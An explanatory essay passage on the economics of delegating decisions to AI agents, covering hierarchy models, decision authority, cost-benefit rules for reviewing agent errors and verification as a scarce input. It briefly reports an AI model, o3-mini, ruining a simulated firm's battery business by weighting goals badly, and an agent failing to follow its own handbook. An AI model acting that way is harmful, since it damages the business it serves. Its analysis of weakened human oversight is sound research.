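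If the aim is to improve decisions, the bank should use its officers where they have information that the software lacks. A customer who contests a refusal may explain that the unpaid bill belonged to a neighbour with the same name. An officer with that new fact is much better placed to judge the case than one who sees only the software's score. Suppose customers contest 5% of 1,000 monthly refusals, and each review takes two hours. The reviews would take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Spending half an hour on every refusal would take 500 hours, or about three full-time jobs, and officers would spend much of that time on cases where they had nothing to add.

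As on delivery platforms, review on request misses everyone who doesn't complain. The bank would therefore also need to audit a random sample of refusals and check whether the software treats any group of customers badly, such as those recent arrivals in Germany. An officer reviewing one file at a time could hardly notice such a pattern, but an analyst with a year of decisions could find it in an afternoon. Such analysts are supervisors too, but a bank needs far fewer of them than it once needed loan officers.

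## Economic models of who decides and who checks

A bank that reviews more of its loan refusals will catch more mistakes but spend more on reviewing. Economists studied this kind of choice long before AI agents existed, using models of who in a firm should decide, who should ask for help and who should check. These models leave out most of what happens in a real firm, but they show which assumptions a prediction depends on, and so what data could prove it wrong.

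### Passing hard problems up

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why firms have specialist problem solvers. Nobody can learn to solve every problem, and it is hard to find the person who knows the answer, so it makes sense for most workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest up. At the kitchenware chain, a buyer would reorder saucepans without help but ask the category manager what to do about a bankrupt supplier.

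Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. Each person has a level of knowledge z, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Workers take the remaining share, 1 − z, to a "solver". Each request uses up some of the solver's time, h, measured as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. The number of workers one solver can support is

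n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If buyers can solve 80% of their problems and h is one tenth, a category manager can support 50 buyers. If the buyers can solve only half of their problems, the number falls to 20. (This ignores queues, which mattered a good deal for the robotaxi staff.)

One way AI can change this is by making it quicker to ask for help, for example by summarising the problem for the manager. If the time each request takes (h) halves, the manager can support twice as many buyers, and the chain needs half as many managers. Ide and Talamàs point out that better communication technology always moves people from problem solving to routine work, which fits the case for cutting layers of management.

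When AI can also do the work, its effect depends on how much it knows. In the model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and firms can use them as workers or solvers. Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as people who were workers before AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as those who were solvers.

Basic AI supplies cheap workers, which lowers workers' wages and increases the demand for solvers, the people who help workers with their questions. The best solvers switch to supervising AI agents, and the most knowledgeable workers become solvers for the remaining human workers. Advanced AI supplies cheap solvers. The least knowledgeable workers take their questions to it, and the weakest human solvers return to routine work.

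For their charts, Ide and Talamàs assume that knowledge is spread evenly across the population and that h is one half. Before AI arrives, about 76% of people are then workers and 24% are solvers. In the model, no human worker knows more than the AI, so if a basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems, at most 42.5% of people can still be workers. No human solver knows less than the AI, so if an advanced AI can solve 85% of problems, at most 15% of people can still be solvers.

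The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, because they can apply what they know to many agents at once. Suppose each agent solves half of its problems alone, and helping with one problem takes a tenth of a manager's time (h = 0.1). The manager can then supervise 20 agents. If the manager can solve 90% of problems, each agent's output rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This adds 8 units across the 20 agents, compared with the 0.9 the manager could produce alone. People who know about as much as the AI always lose. The least knowledgeable lose if the AI is weak, but gain if it is good enough to make up for the competition it creates.

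If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, because it helps them without competing for their work. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power goes unused. A law that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical work supported many implications of this family of models. Recent evidence on AI fits the models less well. Weak hiring of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, while older colleagues do well, looks like the effect of basic AI. Ide and Talamàs also cite evidence that after ChatGPT appeared, job advertisements fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives. But the model predicts that some displaced workers will move up to solve harder problems, and few of the people who left call centres in Revelio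 Labs' data did so.

Ide and Talamàs's weakest assumption is that worthwhile projects outnumber the people and agents available to carry them out, so anyone who leaves one role finds another. In an extension of the model, computing power outstrips the supply of projects, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Data tracking individuals across jobs could distinguish the two cases. If people who know about as much as the AI lost their jobs and did not find other roles, the main version would be wrong.

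The model covers implementers and supervisors but has no strategist. It takes the projects as given and doesn't explain who thought of them.

### Why a firm might leave the decision with a person

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a boss and a subordinate who disagree about which project to choose, unlike Garicano's workers and solvers. Each can try to find out what the possible projects are worth. A boss who has the formal right to decide and is well informed picks their own preferred project. A boss who knows nothing approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because picking a project blindly could be much worse, and so the subordinate has the real authority.

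Bosses with more subordinates have less time to learn about each decision, so more of the real authority shifts to the subordinates. One benefit is that subordinates have more reason to investigate, because they expect their boss to overrule them less often. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always have overloaded bosses.

They also consider an arrangement between prior approval and full delegation, in which the subordinate acts first and the boss can reverse the decision later at some cost. The boss then intervenes only if the damage exceeds that cost. Likewise, if a firm lets an AI agent act and audits it afterwards, the audit can save money only on mistakes that cost less to undo than to leave in place.

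Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model by giving the boss an AI system. The AI finds the project that is best for the firm with probability E, and this takes it no effort. An employee learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which depends on how hard they work. The employee's favourite project is worth somewhat less to the firm, a share α of the best project's value B. Whoever doesn't have the final say can still make a recommendation. The firm can expect to earn:

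- e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B if the employee decides
- E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB if the AI decides

Suppose the best project is worth $100, the buyer's favourite is worth $90, and the AI finds the best one 70% of the time. A buyer who has the final say works hard enough to be informed half the time. If the AI decides, the buyer's research is usually wasted, so the buyer makes less effort and is informed only 30% of the time. The firm earns $80 on average if the buyer decides and $78.10 if the AI does. The firm should therefore leave the decision with the buyer, even though the buyer is informed less often than the AI and doesn't fully share the firm's aims.

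The reason is that the buyer works less hard when the AI has authority. If the buyer worked just as hard, the firm would earn $83.50 by letting the AI decide. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel". Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

This protection for human decision-makers ends once AI improves enough that E reaches α, which is 90% in the example. From then on, the AI should always decide. Before that point, the model implies that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, so that employees stay alert. It may even want an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards projects its employees dislike, because they will then work harder to avoid having to follow it. A company seems unlikely to buy such a product, but it might well avoid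 telling its reviewers how accurate the AI is.

In the model, the right to decide is the only way to motivate the employee. A real firm can also pay a bonus for finding mistakes, or plant some and see who notices. If those methods work, the firm can give the AI the final say and still get careful human research. To test how much authority matters, researchers could give half of a firm's reviewers the final say, let the other half only advise, and count how many planted errors each group catches. If both groups did equally well, the argument from effort would fail.

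There is little direct evidence so far on who holds decision authority. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found such evidence in only 14.

### Prediction and judgement

Another reason strategists could keep their role is that someone has to decide what the firm wants. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction, which estimates how likely each outcome is, and judgement, which determines how good or bad each outcome would be.

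Suppose the kitchenware chain can buy tents from a cheap supplier. The chain will make $40,000 if the tents are sound and lose $100,000 if they leak. An AI system predicts a 20% chance of leaks, so the order is worth 80% × $40,000 − 20% × $100,000, or $12,000 on average. The owner then decides that leaking tents would also do $100,000 of damage to the chain's reputation. The order would now lose $8,000 on average, so the chain should refuse it, even though the prediction hasn't changed.

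Agrawal and colleagues show that as AI makes prediction cheaper, some kinds of human judgement become more valuable and others less. Better prediction lets firms take more risks. This raises the value of noticing a hidden drawback in a risky plan, such as damage to the firm's reputation, but lowers the value of noticing a hidden opportunity. The value of noticing opportunities probably falls because a firm that already takes the risky option more often has less need for someone to point out when it is worth taking.

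They also find that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. In slides on the same work, Gans (2017) considers the case where a person's judgement gets worse as they oversee more situations. In that case, the machine at some point has the real authority, even if nobody planned it.

The division between prediction and judgement was easier to defend when AI systems only produced numbers. A language model can also estimate the damage to the chain's reputation and weigh it against the profit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that agents are increasingly taking over judgement as well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The paper responds to a 2025 model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in which machines need someone to specify their judgement in advance while people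 can adapt. In that model, better AI makes full automation less likely. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the human advantage disappears wherever firms record how decisions turn out, because agents can learn from the records.

Their reply is persuasive for decisions that a firm makes often. If the chain has records of how the owner responded to 500 supplier offers, an AI model could infer how much the owner dislikes the risk of leaks, which turns judgement into a prediction about the owner. The reply is less persuasive for a decision the owner has never faced, and the simulated companies suggest that models can weigh goals badly. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini ruined the old battery business when its instructions emphasised the new one.

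The weakest assumption is therefore that only people can supply judgement. A researcher could test it by asking an AI model and a firm's managers to predict how the owner would settle a series of new trade-offs. If the model did better, the firm would have little reason to keep managers for their judgement. It would still need the owner as a strategist, because the predictions are about the owner's wishes, but it might not need the department that used to advise the owner.

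### When a check is worth its cost

In Garicano's model, workers know when they can't solve a problem, and they ask for help. AI agents often make mistakes they don't detect, as Luna did when it forgot its own handbook, so a firm also has to decide whether to pay someone to look for mistakes that nobody has reported.

Suppose an agent at the kitchenware chain gets a share p of its orders wrong, and each wrong order costs the chain L. A reviewer costs c per order and catches a share d of the wrong ones before they go out. Without review, the chain expects to lose p × L per order. With review, it loses p × (1 − d) × L from the mistakes the reviewer misses, plus the cost c. Review is cheaper if

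p × d × L > c

Review saves money when the error rate, multiplied by the chance of catching an error and the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review. The table applies this rule to a reviewer who costs $4 per order and catches 60% of errors.

| Situation | Benefit of review per order | Worth $4? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of orders are wrong and each costs $500 | $6 | Yes |
| 1% of orders are wrong and each costs $500 | $3 | No |
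| 1% are wrong, and one error in a hundred costs $100,000 instead of $500 | About $9 | Yes |
| 2% are wrong and each costs $500, but the chain bears only $200 of it | $2.40 to the chain, $6 in total | Not to the chain |

The first two rows show that an agent can displace its supervisor even if it makes errors. At error rates below about 1.3%, the chain saves money by dropping the review and accepting the losses from errors.

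The third row reverses this result with an error that happens once in 10,000 orders. Such errors are easy to miss in a trial. If the chain tested the agent on 1,000 orders, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no $100,000 mistake, and the chain would then conclude that review was a waste of money. In this example, review pays only if the reviewer catches at least a tenth of these errors. A firm can sometimes do better by reviewing only orders large enough to do serious harm, or by capping what the agent may spend.

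In the fourth row, customers or suppliers bear most of the loss, so the chain skips a review that would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. If the chain were liable for the full $500, it would do the review even without a law requiring a human reviewer.

The formula leaves out the cost of correct orders that the reviewer blocks. If the reviewer blocks 1% of correct orders and each blocked order costs $200 in lost sales, the benefit of review falls by almost $2 per order. Review would then barely break even in the first row.

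AI reviewers change the calculation greatly because they are cheap. The least expensive reviews in Canale's test cost about four cents, and at that price a reviewer in the first row would only need to catch one error in 250 to pay for itself. If an AI reviewer catches half of the errors before a person checks the work, the person faces an error rate of 1% instead of 2%, and the human review no longer saves more than it costs. Human review might still be worth the money if people were better at spotting the kinds of errors AI reviewers miss, or if those errors were the expensive ones.

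The formula's weakest assumption is that reviewers catch the same share of errors even as errors become rarer. Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people put in less effort as AI improves. If the error rate falls to 1% and an inattentive reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the benefit of review is just $1.50. A firm could test the assumption by planting errors at different rates and checking whether reviewers catch the same share at each rate.

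### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people, and they write it as

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. It can be milliseconds for a program that fails to run and years for an investment in a start-up. The person accountable for the result carries the risk for all that time, even if they read the agent's work in ten minutes.

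Experience lets people judge the work before the outcome is known, but it also raises their wage. If a beginner earning $30 an hour needs eight minutes to check an order, the check costs $4. An expert earning $120 an hour needs only three minutes, but that check costs $6. Catalini and colleagues warn that experts' pay could rise faster than their speed, which would make the most important checks unaffordable.

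A firm will pay for a check only up to a limit, which the paper calls the verification budget. The two costs together divide work into four zones. The table uses the paper's names for the zones and examples from the kitchenware chain.

| | Cheap enough to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: reordering saucepans | Runaway Risk Zone: choosing next decade's product lines |
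| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a display oven | Pure Tacit Zone: earning a supplier's trust |

They expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow because computing power increases faster than people's capacity to check agents' work. They measure the problem with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can mislead because the two shares may cover different tasks. If agents can do 60% of tasks and people can verify 60%, the gap is zero, but people might be able to verify as few as a third of the tasks that agents can do.

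In this account, firms come to resemble a sandwich, in which people decide what they want, agents carry it out, and people verify the result and answer for it. Agents displace implementers whose work can be measured, however prestigious that work is. Strategists still set goals. Supervisors become more valuable, but there may be too few of them because beginners no longer get the practice they need to become experts. Experts also undermine their own position when they write down what they know, because firms can use it to train agents. The developer who turned repeated review comments into an automatic check did this on a small scale.

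Catalini and colleagues count only verified work by agents as productive. This is the least convincing part of their model, because unverified work can be very useful if errors are rare and do little harm. In the second row of the review table, for example, the chain sensibly stops checking, and 99% of the orders are still correct.

The claim that human checking will stay scarce is also true partly by definition. When a check becomes automatic, such as a test that a program has to pass, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, so only human checks still count as verification. They warn that an AI system may share the blind spots of the one it checks, but the AI reviewers in the Bun rewrite still did much useful checking.

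Company records could settle much of this. If verification is the scarce input, firms that use more agents should spend more hours on human checking or suffer more costly errors, and reviewers' pay should rise relative to that of the people who used to do the work. If a firm's output grew tenfold with the same number of reviewers and no more errors, the prediction would be wrong for that firm.

### Tasks that are hard to check

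Some work is both harder for AI to do and harder for people to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the frontier agents' papers. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues add that benchmarks favour precisely specified, automatically graded tasks. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate what AI will do in real use, though they can also understate it.

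If the gap is real, it protects strategists more than implementers. Nobody can quickly grade a chain's decision to sell camping gear, so developers have less feedback to train a model on, and the chain has less evidence for trusting the model. This fits the pattern on the delegation ladder, where companies hand over the decisions they can score.

Open-ended work may be improving more than a verdict of accept or reject can show. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. Progress was steady, and partial scores would have revealed it years earlier, but it looked like a sudden new ability. The earliest attempts were so far off that there would have been nothing to grade, which made the task itself look impossible to verify. One task is a small sample, and verifiable work could still be improving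 faster. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If experts begin to accept the papers, the strategist's protection will depend less on what AI can't do and more on how long a firm must wait to learn whether a strategy worked.
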